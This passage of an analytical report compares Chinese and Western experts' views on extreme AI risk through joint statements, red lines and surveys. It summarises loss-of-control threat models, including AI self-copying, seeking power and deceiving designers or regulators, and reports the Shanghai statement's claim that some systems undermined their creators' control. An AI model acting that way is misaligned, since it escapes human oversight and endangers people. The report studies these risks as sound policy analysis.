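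The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed, but no head of a Chinese company building large models was among the first signatories. This is the clearest difference between the Chinese and American signatories. Signing did not commit anyone to slowing down, as Zhang Ya-Qin's enthusiasm in Tianjin four weeks later showed.

### "Managing AI Risks"

*Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*, published by Bengio, Hinton and colleagues in October 2023, warned of risks from AI and proposed a programme for managing them. Four of its 24 authors worked in China: Andrew Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin and Xue Lan, all at Tsinghua, and Gao Qiqi, a political scientist at the East China University of Political Science and Law in Shanghai. All four were still authors when *Science* published a revised version, *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, in May 2024.

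The argument in the revised version starts with companies' efforts to build autonomous systems, which pursue goals and act in the world. Developers train such a system with a reward signal that usually captures only part of what they want. The training data also never cover every situation, so the system may pursue an unintended goal in a new one. A capable system could then win people's trust, acquire money, exploit weaknesses in software and copy itself across the world's servers, as computer worms already do. People might also hand over control themselves. If autonomous systems become faster and cheaper than human workers, companies and armies that insist on checking every decision will lose to those that don't. The authors thought either route could lead to an irreversible loss of control and possibly to extinction.

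This argument doesn't depend on a machine becoming conscious, so it avoids the ambiguity in some Chinese scientists' warnings. Yao, Zhang, Xue and Gao signed an explanation that closely resembles the one Bengio gave the US Senate.

They also agreed on measures. Concordia AI reported that the October version already called for frontier models to be registered and tested for dangerous capabilities, and for companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethics. Under the more detailed revised version, developers would have to make a "safety case", a structured argument, backed by evidence, that their system keeps risk within acceptable limits. Makers of aircraft and medical devices already do this. Governments would protect whistleblowers, monitor supercomputers and give outside auditors full access to a model from the start of its development.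 For exceptionally capable systems, governments would need the power to require licences or stop development.

Bengio and colleagues wanted strict rules to take effect automatically when AI reached certain capabilities, and to relax if progress slowed. Experts who disagree about when AGI will arrive can all support such rules, because someone who expects it in 2045 would expect the strict rules to apply only much later. This was probably the paper's most useful idea for an international agreement, because neither Chinese nor Western experts agreed among themselves about timing.

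The authors called their work a "consensus paper", meaning that the revised version's 25 authors agreed with one another. They wrote in that version's abstract that researchers had not reached a consensus on how extreme risks arise or how to manage them.

### The Ditchley statement

Bengio, Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin and Stuart Russell convened the first International Dialogue on AI Safety at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford. The research nonprofit FAR.AI organised and facilitated the meeting with CHAI, Russell's centre at Berkeley, and the Ditchley Foundation, according to FAR.AI's *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023). CHAI published the meeting's statement on 31 October, a day before the British summit opened. Four of its 19 signatories worked in mainland China: Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Zeng and Zhang Hongjiang, then the chairman of BAAI.

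The signatories said that frontier systems might soon be able to help terrorists develop weapons of mass destruction, and that there was a serious risk of future systems escaping human control. They also said that AI might pose an existential risk "in the coming decades". Chinese experts had said little about AI and weapons in their own speeches that year, so the sentence on terrorists is some of the best evidence that any of them shared this worry. It is not strong evidence, because others may have wanted the subject included.

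The signatories made four main recommendations. First, governments should require registration of every model above a certain level of capability. Anyone who created, sold or used such a model would have to register it, including open-source copies and models derived from them. This would have burdened Chinese developers heavily too, since several were releasing models that anyone could download. Governments should also monitor large data centres, track accidents and require independent audits. Concordia AI pointed out that China already had a register of algorithms and security reviews, though neither dealt with frontier risks. Registration was therefore less of a departure for the Chinese signatories than for the Americans.

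Second, the signatories called for clear red lines. If a system crossed one, its operators would have to shut down the system and every copy immediately, and governments would cooperate to keep this possible. The signatories did not say what the red lines should be. They also did not explain how to shut down a model that thousands of people had already downloaded, since a register would help only with the copies people registered.

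The third recommendation was the most radical. Developers would have to show, "to regulators' satisfaction", that their system would not cross the red lines, both before release and, for the most advanced models, during training. Russell said that developers who could not do this could not build or deploy their systems, "full stop". Yet the signatories wrote that adequate safety would take "immense research progress". Taken literally, the two statements amount to a request to halt the most advanced models until that progress came, which goes well beyond a six-month pause. Probably not all 19 signatories read them that way.

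The Ditchley Park statement of October 2023 called on leading AI developers to commit at least a third of their AI research and development spending to safety. It also called on government agencies to fund academic and nonprofit research on AI safety and governance in at least the same proportion.

The statement's Chinese version is slightly firmer than the English. It uses *jiang* (将), "will", where the English has "may pose" for AI's existential risk. Developers "must" prove their case to obtain approval in the Chinese version, while in the English they "should" satisfy regulators. These differences may be accidents of translation, but they count against the suspicion that Chinese scientists accepted strong words in English and softened them for readers at home.

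### A third, a fifth or a tenth

Zhang Ya-Qin twice supported the joint texts' figure of one third in October. In late November he suggested a tenth, and Kai-Fu Lee, who had signed none of the four texts, suggested a fifth. The third is a share of spending on AI research and development, Lee's fifth is a share of researchers, and Zhang's tenth is a share of capital, though Sixth Tone presents all three figures as signs of the same concern.

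Zhang's later proposal, a tenth of capital, is much weaker than a third of research spending if a company puts most of its money into research and computing, as companies that train large models usually do. The two amounts would be equal for a company that has 100 million yuan and spends 30 million of it on AI research, since both would be 10 million yuan. Lee's proposed fifth is also probably weaker than it looks, because it would not require the company to give its safety researchers a fifth of the computing power.

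Zhang may have seen a third as an ideal and a tenth as something investors might accept. He may also have gone along with a figure that mattered more to other signatories. Either way, signing a long statement did not mean he would argue for every part of it when he spoke for himself.

### Was it a small circle?

A common objection to using joint texts as evidence is that the same few Chinese experts keep signing them. The table lists each text's signatories who work in mainland China. The column for the pause letter is incomplete, and four people may have signed the extinction statement after 2023.

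| Name | Pause letter | Extinction statement | "Managing AI Risks" | Ditchley statement | Texts signed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeng Yi | yes | yes | | yes | 3 |
| Zhang Ya-Qin | | yes | yes | yes | 3 |
| Andrew Yao | | | yes | yes | 2 |
| Huang Tiejun | yes | | | | 1 |
| Zhan Xianyuan | | yes | | | 1 |
| Xue Lan | | | yes | | 1 |
| Gao Qiqi | | | yes | | 1 |
| Zhang Hongjiang | | | | yes | 1 |
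| Zhang Jianyi, Qin Hongwei, Cai Hengjin, Brian Tse | | by October 2024 | | | 1 each |

Excluding the last row, eight people gave 13 signatures, and Zeng, Zhang Ya-Qin and Yao gave eight of those. Four of the eight people worked at Tsinghua, two led or had led BAAI, and only Gao Qiqi worked outside Beijing. Including the last row brings the total to 12 people, of whom only Zeng, Zhang and Yao signed more than once. China has many thousands of AI researchers, so the objection is correct for 2023.

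Some Western experts also signed several of the texts. Bengio, Russell, Dawn Song of Berkeley and Gillian Hadfield of Toronto all signed the extinction statement, the October paper and the Ditchley statement. But hundreds of other Western researchers signed the extinction statement, while very few Chinese researchers did. Part of this difference may come from how the texts circulated. American organisations wrote both the pause letter and the extinction statement, and the Future of Life Institute offered translations of the pause letter in French, Arabic and Brazilian Portuguese but not in Chinese. Some Chinese engineers may never have seen the letter, so the lack of their signatures does not show that they rejected it.

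The circle of experts is small, but the usual reply is that it is influential. Concordia AI noted that Xue Lan and Gao Qiqi sat on the science ministry's national expert committee on AI governance, and BAAI is a state-backed laboratory. *The State of AI Safety in China* reports that Premier Li Qiang spoke of "red lines" that AI must not cross at Davos in January 2024, less than three months after the Ditchley statement. MIRI also quotes a later official remark about being able "to press the stop button at critical moments", which resembles the demand for a shutdown procedure.

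The advisers did have access to Premier Li, but it is harder to show that they influenced him. Chinese officials had used "red lines" for many other subjects long before the Ditchley meeting, and Li could have taken the phrase from that usage. Advisers who reach a premier may matter more for policy than a thousand engineers do, but their views are not evidence of what the engineers think.

### What a signature can show

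The people who signed these texts may not be representative of Chinese or Western experts. The organisers of a dialogue choose whom to invite, and an invited expert who dislikes the draft can leave without anyone hearing of it. An open letter also leaves no record of those who read it and refused to sign. The number of signatories shows how many people accepted a text, but it can't be used to calculate the share of Chinese or Western experts who agreed without knowing how many others had the chance to sign.

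Who wrote each text also matters. Chinese supporters of the pause letter and the extinction statement could only accept or reject a text that an American organisation had prepared. Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin had more say at Ditchley, as two of the four convenors, and CHAI says the participants produced the statement at the meeting. But the organisers were Western, and they had founded the series to prevent the worst outcomes of AI, including extinction. The participants knew the general direction of the statement before they arrived.

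Everyone signed as an individual. Three Tsinghua professors recommended spending a third of AI budgets on safety, but this did not commit the university to doing so. Signatories did not always act on the texts either. Elon Musk, whose name appears in *List of Signatories in the Letter* (2023), an unofficial copy of the early names on the pause letter, launched his own AI company a few months later. Signatures are good evidence for the first three levels of convergence, but almost no evidence for the fourth, which is action.

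Even with these limits, the October texts are the strongest evidence from 2023 that Chinese and Western experts agreed on measures. The texts are too specific for a signatory to have misunderstood the main point, and some of the demands would have been expensive for the institutions the signatories led or advised.

### The red lines of Beijing

The second dialogue took place in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024, with BAAI as the local partner. The participants defined five red lines themselves, a task the Ditchley signatories had left to governments. The wording of the first comes from Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI ‘Red Lines’*, and that of the others from DailyAI's *Western, Chinese scientists draw AI development ‘red lines’* (2024).

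1. Replication or improvement: no system should "be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance". Building a new system of similar or greater ability counts as copying.
2. Power seeking: no system should act to increase its power and influence unduly.
3. Weapons: no system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the conventions on biological and chemical weapons.
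4. Cyberattacks: no system should be able to carry out, on its own, cyberattacks that cause serious financial loss or equivalent harm.
5. Deception: no system should be able to mislead its designers or regulators consistently about whether it could or would cross one of the other four lines.

The lines on replication, cyberattacks and deception forbid the ability itself, not only its use. A laboratory would cross the cyberattack line by training a model that could carry out a serious attack, even if it never did. The other two lines are vaguer, and signatories could disagree about whether a particular model had "unduly" increased its influence or "substantially" helped a weapons designer. The list is therefore good evidence that Chinese and Western experts feared the same five things, but weaker evidence that they would agree on when a developer should stop.

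The Beijing signatories included people from Chinese companies, who had been largely missing from the 2023 texts. These included Zhang Peng, chief executive of the model developer Zhipu AI; Li Hang, head of research at ByteDance; and Tian Tian, chief executive of RealAI. Fu Ying, a former deputy foreign minister, also signed.

On the second day the scientists presented the red lines to senior Chinese officials and company heads, including Kai-Fu Lee. Officials "expressed enthusiasm about the consensus statement", according to FAR.AI's *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024). The only account of this enthusiasm comes from the organisers, and expressing it committed the officials to little. Digital Watch's *Western and Chinese researchers identify ‘red lines’ to prevent AI existential risks* infers tacit government support from the officials' attendance. It would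 be safer to infer only that the government did not object to a meeting in Beijing on the possible extinction of humanity.

### Venice and Shanghai

The third meeting, in Venice in September 2024, was about what governments should do if prevention failed. The signatories called AI safety a "global public good", meaning that every country benefits from it, whichever country pays. They proposed international agreements on preparing for emergencies and a framework in which developers would give stronger guarantees of safety as their models became more capable. AGORA's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) also calls on states to encourage AI safety institutes and fund research on verification, which would let one country check another's claims about its AI systems.

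The Venice signatories, quoted in Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, wrote that experts agreed systems surpassing human intelligence were likely "in the coming decades", with many "believing they will arrive imminently". This wording leaves the disagreement about timing open, so almost anyone worried about AGI could sign it.

The fourth meeting took place in Shanghai from 22 to 25 July 2025. This time the signatories wrote about existing AI systems as well as future ones, stating that some had already shown both the ability and the tendency to undermine their creators' attempts to control them. They called for safety evaluations and monitoring before and after release, systems that are "safe by design", and red lines that outsiders could verify, with an international body to coordinate the standards. The demand for verification addressed the main weakness of the Beijing list and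 implied that, 16 months later, nobody was checking whether AI systems stayed within the red lines.

The number of signatories based in mainland China was four at Ditchley, 13 in Beijing, 12 in Venice and 15 in Shanghai. These figures come from IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* and FAR.AI's *International Dialogues on AI Safety*. The Venice figure includes Zhang Ya-Qin. Both sources list him as attending, but only FAR.AI lists him as a signatory.

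Twenty-five people based in mainland China signed at least one of the four statements. Only Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin signed all of them. Of the eight early signatories in the table, all but Zhan signed at least one statement. The Shanghai statement added Zhu Yibo, a co-founder of the AI company StepFun, and two staff members of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a think tank under the industry ministry.

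The objection that the signatories were a small circle is therefore weaker for 2025 than for 2023. It still has some force, because 25 people is not many and the organisers invited them. Nobody working at Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent or DeepSeek signed any of the four statements, although these companies were among China's most important developers of large models. The organisers planned a fifth meeting for early 2026, but it is unclear whether it took place.

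### Superintelligence and the texts of 2026

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a new statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and controllably, and the public strongly supported it. More than 700 people had signed by the first day, according to RTHK's *Over 700 leaders urge caution in super AI race* (2025), and the institute later counted more than 134,000 signatures. Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin were among the early signatories.

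Neither Yao nor Zhang is known to have signed the pause letter in 2023, so they may have become more worried. But a pause in 2023 would also have stopped work that companies were already doing, whereas this prohibition concerned systems that nobody had yet built. Not all signatories read the prohibition the same way. The Decoder's *The AI pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence* reports Russell's view that it was not a ban "or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a proposal to require adequate safety measures. On Russell's reading, Yao and Zhang had signed something close to the Ditchley demand for proof before deployment.

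The joint texts of 2026 are more technical and reveal less about what individual experts believe. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) came out of a meeting in May and is meant to attract investment in safety research. Those listed in it include Pan Xudong of Fudan University, who had also signed the Shanghai statement, and people from Huawei and Zhejiang University. The chair of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) has ultimate responsibility for its contents, so being named as a contributor is not the same as signing it.

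In April 2026, 16 Chinese scientific societies issued a joint document on AI governance without Western co-signers. Weeks earlier, several Chinese organisations had turned away from NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, because it would not accept papers from some Chinese scholars under American sanctions. The societies asked for safe and responsible AI, but according to CoinGeek's *Chinese groups push for neutral global AI governance* they were mostly concerned with equal access. They opposed technological hegemony, academic barriers and exclusive "small circles", meaning groups of countries that shut China out. The societies had a recent grievance and were speaking as institutions, so their document does not contradict what Yao or Zeng signed as individuals. But it suggests that Chinese scientific organisations did not yet have the same priorities as the dialogues.

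## What surveys found

Speeches and signatures show that some Chinese experts worried about extreme risks in 2023, but not how common the worry was. Pollsters can measure that if they survey a representative group, and can compare how much weight Chinese and Western experts gave the risks if they ask similar people in both places the same question. Few surveys from these years meet either condition.

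### A Chinese poll on the pause

Zeng Yi, who had signed the pause letter, began asking people in China about it almost at once. He and three colleagues from the Center for Long-term AI and the Chinese Academy of Sciences had collected 566 anonymous answers online by 4 April 2023. They reported the results in *Voices from China on "Pause Giant AI Experiments"*:

- 27.39 per cent supported pausing the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months.
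- 5.65 per cent supported a six-month pause on all research on large models.
- 30.57 per cent opposed a pause.
- 29.51 per cent did not believe a pause would work.

The respondents agreed much more about regulation, with 90.81 per cent wanting a mandatory framework for ethics, safety and governance to cover all large models used in social services. Most also expected further work on large models to have a positive effect, 86.04 per cent on society and 84.1 per cent on themselves.

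In their written comments, supporters of a pause mentioned opaque models, loss of control, misuse, unemployment and threats to human existence. Some opponents thought the benefits outweighed the drawbacks or nobody could stop the research. Others thought people overrated large models, so there was nothing to fear.

The two groups who supported some kind of pause add up to 33.04 per cent (187 people), against 30.57 per cent (173 people) opposed. This lead of 14 people is too small to report as even a narrow win for the pause, because the opponents would have led if eight supporters had answered the other way.

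Statisticians express this kind of uncertainty as a standard error, which is roughly how far a result would typically vary if the pollsters drew a new random sample of the same size. For the gap between two answers to the same question, the formula is:

√[(p₁ + p₂ − (p₁ − p₂)²) / n]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two shares and n is the number of respondents. With 0.3304, 0.3057 and 566, the standard error is about 0.034, or 3.4 percentage points, which is larger than the 2.5-point lead. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from a lead of about 4 points for the opponents to a lead of about 9 points for the supporters, so neither side was meaningfully ahead.

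That calculation makes the poll look more reliable than it is, because it assumes a random sample. These respondents chose to fill in an online questionnaire from an institute known for its concern about AI. Before the poll, 92.05 per cent already knew about large models, which was probably not true of the Chinese public in early April 2023. The four answers add up to only 93.12 per cent. The other 39 people, nearly three times the lead, chose something else or nothing.

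### The people who build large models

The respondents who worked on large models themselves are the most interesting for a study of experts, but Zeng and his colleagues report their answers inconsistently. They write in one sentence that 45.71 per cent of those who opposed the pause worked on large models, and in another that 45.71 per cent of those who worked on large models opposed the pause.

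The 45.71 per cent must be the share of practitioners who opposed the pause, not the share of opponents who were practitioners. There were 173 opponents, and no whole number of them comes to 45.71 per cent (79 would be 45.66 per cent and 80 would be 46.24). But 32 people out of 70 is 45.71 per cent, and a group of 70 also fits the pollsters' other figure for these practitioners, 81.43 per cent in favour of mandatory rules, which would be 57 people. The group may have been larger, since multiples of 70 fit as well.

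If the poll included 70 developers of large models, the standard error on the 45.71 per cent who opposed a pause is about 6 points. The true figure in a similar population could be anywhere from about 34 to 57 per cent, so the poll can't show whether most Chinese developers of large models opposed a pause. It does suggest that they were more likely to oppose one than other people were. Among the remaining 496 respondents, 141 opposed a pause, or 28 per cent. The gap of 17 points is almost three times its standard error. Both calculations assume random sampling.

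The result on regulation is clearer, since 57 of the 70 practitioners wanted mandatory rules, a large majority even in a small group. At least 19 of the 32 practitioners who opposed the pause must have been among them. In the whole sample, 143 of the pause's 173 opponents (82.66 per cent) wanted mandatory rules, so opposing the pause evidently did not mean opposing regulation. But this result is weak evidence of concern about extreme risks, because the question combined ethics, safety and governance, and a respondent could say yes while thinking only of privacy or forbidden content.

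### American polls on the same letter

American polls found much more support for a pause. On 3 April 2023 the polling company YouGov (2023) told 20,810 American adults that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed a letter about "profound risks to society and humanity". It then asked about a six-month pause on "some kinds of AI development", and 69 per cent were in favour. YouGov later tested three versions of the question, and support ranged from 58 to 61 per cent.

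Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, suspected that mentioning 1,000 leaders might push people towards agreeing. In April it surveyed 2,444 American adults, weighting the sample to match the population. Its question referred only to "some" technology leaders and added that others disagreed with them. Support fell to 51 per cent, still twice the level of opposition.

A year later, Corvino and Li, two researchers in Beijing, asked 1,028 Chinese students a similar question. *Survey: How Do Elite Chinese Students Feel About the Risks of AI?* (2024) reports that 35 per cent favoured a worldwide pause of at least six months and 43 per cent opposed it.

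| Poll | Respondents | For a pause | Against | Other answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeng and colleagues, April 2023 | 566 volunteers in China | 33% | 31% | 30% thought it would not work |
| YouGov, 3 April 2023 | 20,810 US adults | 69% | 13% | 18% unsure |
| YouGov, three wordings, April 2023 | US adults | 58–61% | 19–23% | |
| Rethink Priorities, April 2023 | 2,444 US adults | 51% | 25% | 24% neutral or unsure |
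| Corvino and Li, April 2024 | 1,028 students in Beijing | 35% | 43% | 21% neutral or unsure |

The greater American support for a pause in the table may partly reflect who was surveyed and what they were asked. The American pollsters questioned the general public, while the Chinese respondents were students or people who mostly knew the technology well. American AI developers might have been as hostile to a pause as Chinese ones. Zeng also asked about pausing systems more powerful than GPT-4, a more definite proposal than a pause on "some kinds" of development.

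The answer options matter even more. Zeng and his colleagues let people say that a pause would not work, and 167 did. Americans with the same opinion had to say they supported the pause, opposed it or were unsure. If all 167 had supported the pause when given only those choices, Chinese support would have been 63 per cent, slightly higher than in most of the American polls. If none had, it would have stayed at 33 per cent, well below the American level.

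Results also varied considerably between American polls. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, lists two YouGov polls on a six-month pause and describes them in identical words, but 56 per cent were in favour in the first and 80 per cent in the second. Almost nobody in the second poll was undecided, which probably explains part of the difference. In another poll, only 49 per cent supported a "legally enforced" pause on advanced research. These differences are about as large as the apparent difference between the two countries.

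### An earlier survey of scholars and the public

Zeng had already conducted a larger survey in China, before ChatGPT popularised the subject. *Whether We Can and Should Develop Strong AI* (Zeng and Sun, 2023) reports 1,032 valid answers from May to July 2021. It uses "strong AI" to mean AI that matches or surpasses humans in all aspects of intelligence. About 14 per cent of respondents were AI scholars and another 15 per cent developed AI technology. The rest included other scientists, scholars in the humanities and social sciences, and people in other occupations.

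Most respondents believed that strong AI was possible, and 77.13 per cent thought people should develop it, but 68.41 per cent thought it posed an existential risk. If everyone answered both questions, at least 45 per cent held both opinions, so many Chinese respondents evidently did not consider the risk enough reason not to develop strong AI.

Zeng and Sun's survey included 63 senior people, invited through BAAI and three Chinese professional societies, who held honours from those bodies. Their answers were similar. Of those who answered, 72.13 per cent (about 44 people) saw an existential risk and 79.03 per cent (about 49) wanted strong AI. This is some of the best evidence that the concern extended beyond the few scientists who gave speeches and signed statements. When Zeng and Sun asked respondents to describe the risks in their own words, the most common worry was that strong AI would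 be uncontrollable. These written answers are better evidence than ticked boxes that respondents had loss of control in mind.

Zeng and Sun released the questionnaire publicly and shared it through posts and groups on WeChat, China's main messaging app. Huang Tiejun, who had also spoken early about existential risk, helped them reach the professional societies. Sharing the questionnaire on WeChat probably skewed the sample, because people who follow an expert on AI ethics are more likely than others to have thought about existential risk.

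The question was also very easy to answer yes to, because Zeng and Sun asked whether strong AI poses an existential risk without mentioning probability. Someone could reasonably say yes whether they put the danger at one in a thousand or thought extinction nearly certain. The 68 per cent who said yes recognised the risk, but their answers don't show how much weight they gave it.

Zeng and Sun found that 89.08 per cent of respondents chose some date for the arrival of strong AI, including the open-ended option "after 2120". The most common choice was 2050. Corvino and Li wrongly cite the result as though around 90 per cent expected strong AI only after 2120. Zeng and Sun compared their result with an earlier survey of AI scholars outside China, for whom they give a date of 2109, and suggested that Chinese scholars expected strong AI somewhat later. The 89.08 per cent figure can't show that,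 because it includes people who chose 2050.

### Researchers at international conferences

AI Impacts has asked more precise questions in its surveys of researchers around the world who publish at leading AI conferences. It defines "high-level machine intelligence" as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

In the 2016 survey reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the combined forecast of Asian respondents put machines that outperform humans at every task 30 years away, while that of North Americans put them 74 years away. The median was 28 years for respondents from China and 76 for those from the United States. Zeng and Sun inferred the opposite about Chinese scholars. The usual explanation for a lack of concern, that AGI seems too distant to matter, would therefore apply better to the Americans in this survey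 than to the Chinese.

However, "from China" here means having a first degree from a Chinese university, and many of the Asian respondents had since moved abroad to study or work. A Tsinghua graduate who had spent ten years at Google in California would count as Chinese, although his opinions might have been influenced more by his colleagues than by his university.

The next relevant survey took place in October 2023, the same month as the Ditchley meeting. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports answers from 2,778 researchers, 15 per cent of those the survey reached. It breaks down some results by the region where respondents took their first degree, but gives no separate figure for China.

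Respondents who had studied in Asia expected high-level machine intelligence 11 years earlier than other respondents. The gap between Asians and North Americans in 2016 was much larger, at 44 years, although that comparison used different groups and Grace and colleagues have since recruited from more conferences. The median estimate of the risk of human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power was 10 per cent among those educated in Asia and 5 per cent among those educated in North America or Europe.

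People usually answer such questions in round numbers, so a modest difference in opinion can move the median from 5 per cent to 10. The doubled median therefore doesn't show that Asian researchers were twice as worried. In another part of the same survey, Grace and colleagues asked respondents to divide 100 per cent among five possible long-run outcomes, and the median for "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" was 5 per cent in every region. Researchers educated in Asia were slightly more hopeful about the other outcomes. They gave a median of 15 per cent to an extremely good future and 10 per cent to a moderately bad one, while North Americans gave 10 and 15 per cent.

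In the survey by Grace and colleagues, the wording of the questions often affected forecasts more than where respondents had studied. Respondents who gave the probability that machines would reach human level by certain years produced a forecast of 34 years, while those who gave the years in which certain probabilities would be reached produced a forecast of 17. When the researchers asked about automating all occupations instead of all tasks, the combined forecast moved from 2047 to 2116. Because wording changed the forecasts this much, an 11-year gap between regions is hard to interpret.

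Across the whole survey, about 35 per cent of researchers thought slower AI progress would be best for humanity, 38 per cent preferred faster progress, and the rest preferred the current speed. But 70 per cent wanted society to give more priority to AI safety research. Zeng's respondents had similarly split over the pause in April, while nearly all of them supported regulation. The similarity is suggestive, but the questions differed too much to show that the two groups agreed on measures.

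### "Asian" researchers and researchers in Asia

A later survey shows that a researcher's region of origin can be a misleading guide to where they live. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) is mainly about whether machines could have experiences, but it also recorded where AI researchers came from and where they lived. It found that 265 researchers came from Asia, 49.3 per cent of those who answered, but only 98 researchers, or 18.1 per cent, lived there. Even if all 98 were originally from Asia, nearly two-thirds of the Asian researchers in the sample lived elsewhere.

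If the 2023 conference authors were similar, most of Grace's "Asian" respondents probably lived outside Asia. Those in Asia would have included people in India, Japan, South Korea and Singapore as well as China. The regional figures are therefore evidence about people who grew up or studied in Asia, and only indirectly about laboratories in Beijing or Shanghai.

*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) reports an older survey that separates China from the rest of Asia, again by where respondents took their first degree. In the autumn of 2019, 524 machine-learning researchers rated, from 0 to 3, how important it was for companies and governments to manage various problems over the next ten years. The average rating for the risks of US–China competition over AI was 2.26 among researchers educated in China, 1.90 among those educated in the United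 States and 1.59 among those educated in Europe. The difference between the first two averages was not statistically significant.

This comparison is fairer than most because both groups answered the same question in the same survey. But each person saw only five of the 13 problems, so about 200 people from all countries would have rated each one. With groups this small, the lack of a significant difference doesn't prove that they agreed. Competition between two countries is also a different danger from an AI system escaping control, although it could make companies and governments less careful. Across the whole sample, 68 per cent wanted AI safety to have higher priority, almost the same share as AI Impacts found four years later.

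### Students at Tsinghua and Peking universities

The 2024 student survey is useful because Corvino and Li borrowed several of their questions from American polls. They recruited 510 students at Tsinghua and 518 at Peking University through online forums open only to each university's students, and paid them a few yuan each. Many of these students will work in Chinese AI companies or government, but they were not yet experts.

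Eighty per cent of respondents thought AI would do more good than harm. Only 17 per cent thought it could threaten the human race, while 64 per cent disagreed. They ranked misaligned AI last among possible causes of human extinction, behind nuclear war, natural disaster, climate change and pandemics. Half expected AI to become more intelligent than people.

Corvino and Li conclude that these students were less worried about existential threats from AI than people in Europe and the United States. Their own comparisons only partly support this. YouGov found that 44 per cent of Americans thought AI was very or somewhat likely to cause extinction, but its question set no time limit. When Rethink Priorities asked about specific periods, 22 per cent thought extinction from AI was at least moderately likely in the next 50 years, and 9 per cent thought so for the next ten. The students' 17 per cent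 falls between those two results. When Rethink Priorities asked Americans to choose the most likely cause of extinction, AI came last, with 4 per cent choosing it.

The students were, if anything, more worried about AI day to day than Americans were. About 31 per cent were concerned about its effects on their lives and 49 per cent were not, whereas 72 per cent of Americans told Rethink Priorities that they worried little or not at all.

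The students also ranked the risks that AI itself might cause. Surveillance and loss of privacy received the most first choices, with 26.64 per cent, and existential risk came second. This is compatible with the finding that few students thought AI could threaten humanity, because a student might think extinction from AI very unlikely and still regard it as one of the worst things AI could do.

Of the respondents, 85.3 per cent wanted the Chinese government to regulate AI, and 60.7 per cent doubted that AI would be developed safely without cooperation between China and the United States. The summary at the top of the article wrongly gives these figures as 31 and 7 per cent, apparently because digits are missing.

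Both answers agree with official policy, so they deserve somewhat less weight. The published results were anonymous, but students had to provide their WeChat IDs to get paid, and some may have answered cautiously. They had less reason for caution on the pause or on extinction, where the government had not given them an obvious answer to repeat. They also ranked surveillance as their top worry, which suggests that many were willing to give an answer that officials might dislike.

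### Newer surveys of experts

Surveys since 2023 have shown how much the answers depend on which experts researchers choose. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 people, most of them academics, and grouped them by profession. Respondents rated from 1 to 5 how strongly they agreed that people generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI. Safety researchers averaged 1.57 and people in industry 3.57. Only about ten safety researchers took part, but a two-point difference on a five-point scale is very large.

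A comparison of Chinese and Western experts would be badly misleading if one group contained more safety researchers than the other, since it would present a difference between professions as a difference between countries. This could happen because Western safety researchers are easy to find through their organisations, while a pollster in China might have to rely on ordinary conference authors.

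For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers in 2025. Twenty of them considered the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks. The institutions named in the paper are all Western, so the interviews are not evidence about China.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts from several countries. The organisers invited 826 people from their own database or on the recommendation of other participants, and 163 of them completed the survey. The other 109 came through an open form and professional networks. Such a panel can show which risks its members take seriously, but its membership depends on the organisers' contacts and on who volunteers. A few Chinese members recruited this way would not represent Chinese experts as a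 whole. Surveys of the field may also include too many researchers who are optimistic about AI, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026).

### No matched samples

None of these surveys put the same question about frontier risks to matched samples of experts working in China and in the West. Grace and colleagues asked a suitable question but grouped people by where they had studied. Zeng and Sun surveyed senior experts in China but no Western ones, and the answers to their yes-or-no question can't be compared with the probabilities that Grace and colleagues collected.

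*Cultural Dimensions of AI Perception* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024) reports a small survey of non-experts, in which 60 people in China and 52 in Germany judged the same short descriptions of what AI might do in the next ten years. The Chinese participants were more optimistic. Yet perceived risk influenced their overall judgement of AI more than it influenced the Germans' judgement, which depended much more on the expected benefits.

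Broader claims about Chinese enthusiasm for AI also deserve caution. ChinAI's *Artificial Challenged Intelligence* mentions a 2019 poll in which 20 per cent of Chinese respondents answered "don't know" to a question about AI. In another survey, 17 per cent of Chinese respondents supported private companies' use of facial recognition, compared with 30 per cent of Americans.

A better survey of experts would not be very difficult to design. Researchers could recruit authors from the same conferences, ask where each one works now, and compare people with similar jobs and experience. They would need to test the questions in both languages and name specific hazards, because a Chinese question about *anquan* could measure concern about hackers or censorship. The main practical difficulty would be finding enough people. In the 2025 survey that recorded where researchers lived, only 98 lived in Asia,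 and dividing them by country and profession might leave only a handful in each group.

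## What researchers and laboratories in each country worked on

The work that researchers and companies did also indicates how seriously they took frontier risks, because a research project takes months and a safety test can delay a product, whereas answering a survey question takes seconds. This evidence is imperfect, since researchers also follow grants and fashion, and companies may do safety work that they never publish. Sheehan, at the Carnegie Endowment, cited the growing number of Chinese research papers as part of his evidence that China shared Western concerns. The papers are stronger evidence of shared concern at universities and state-backed laboratories than at the companies that built most of China's large models.

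### Counting Chinese safety papers

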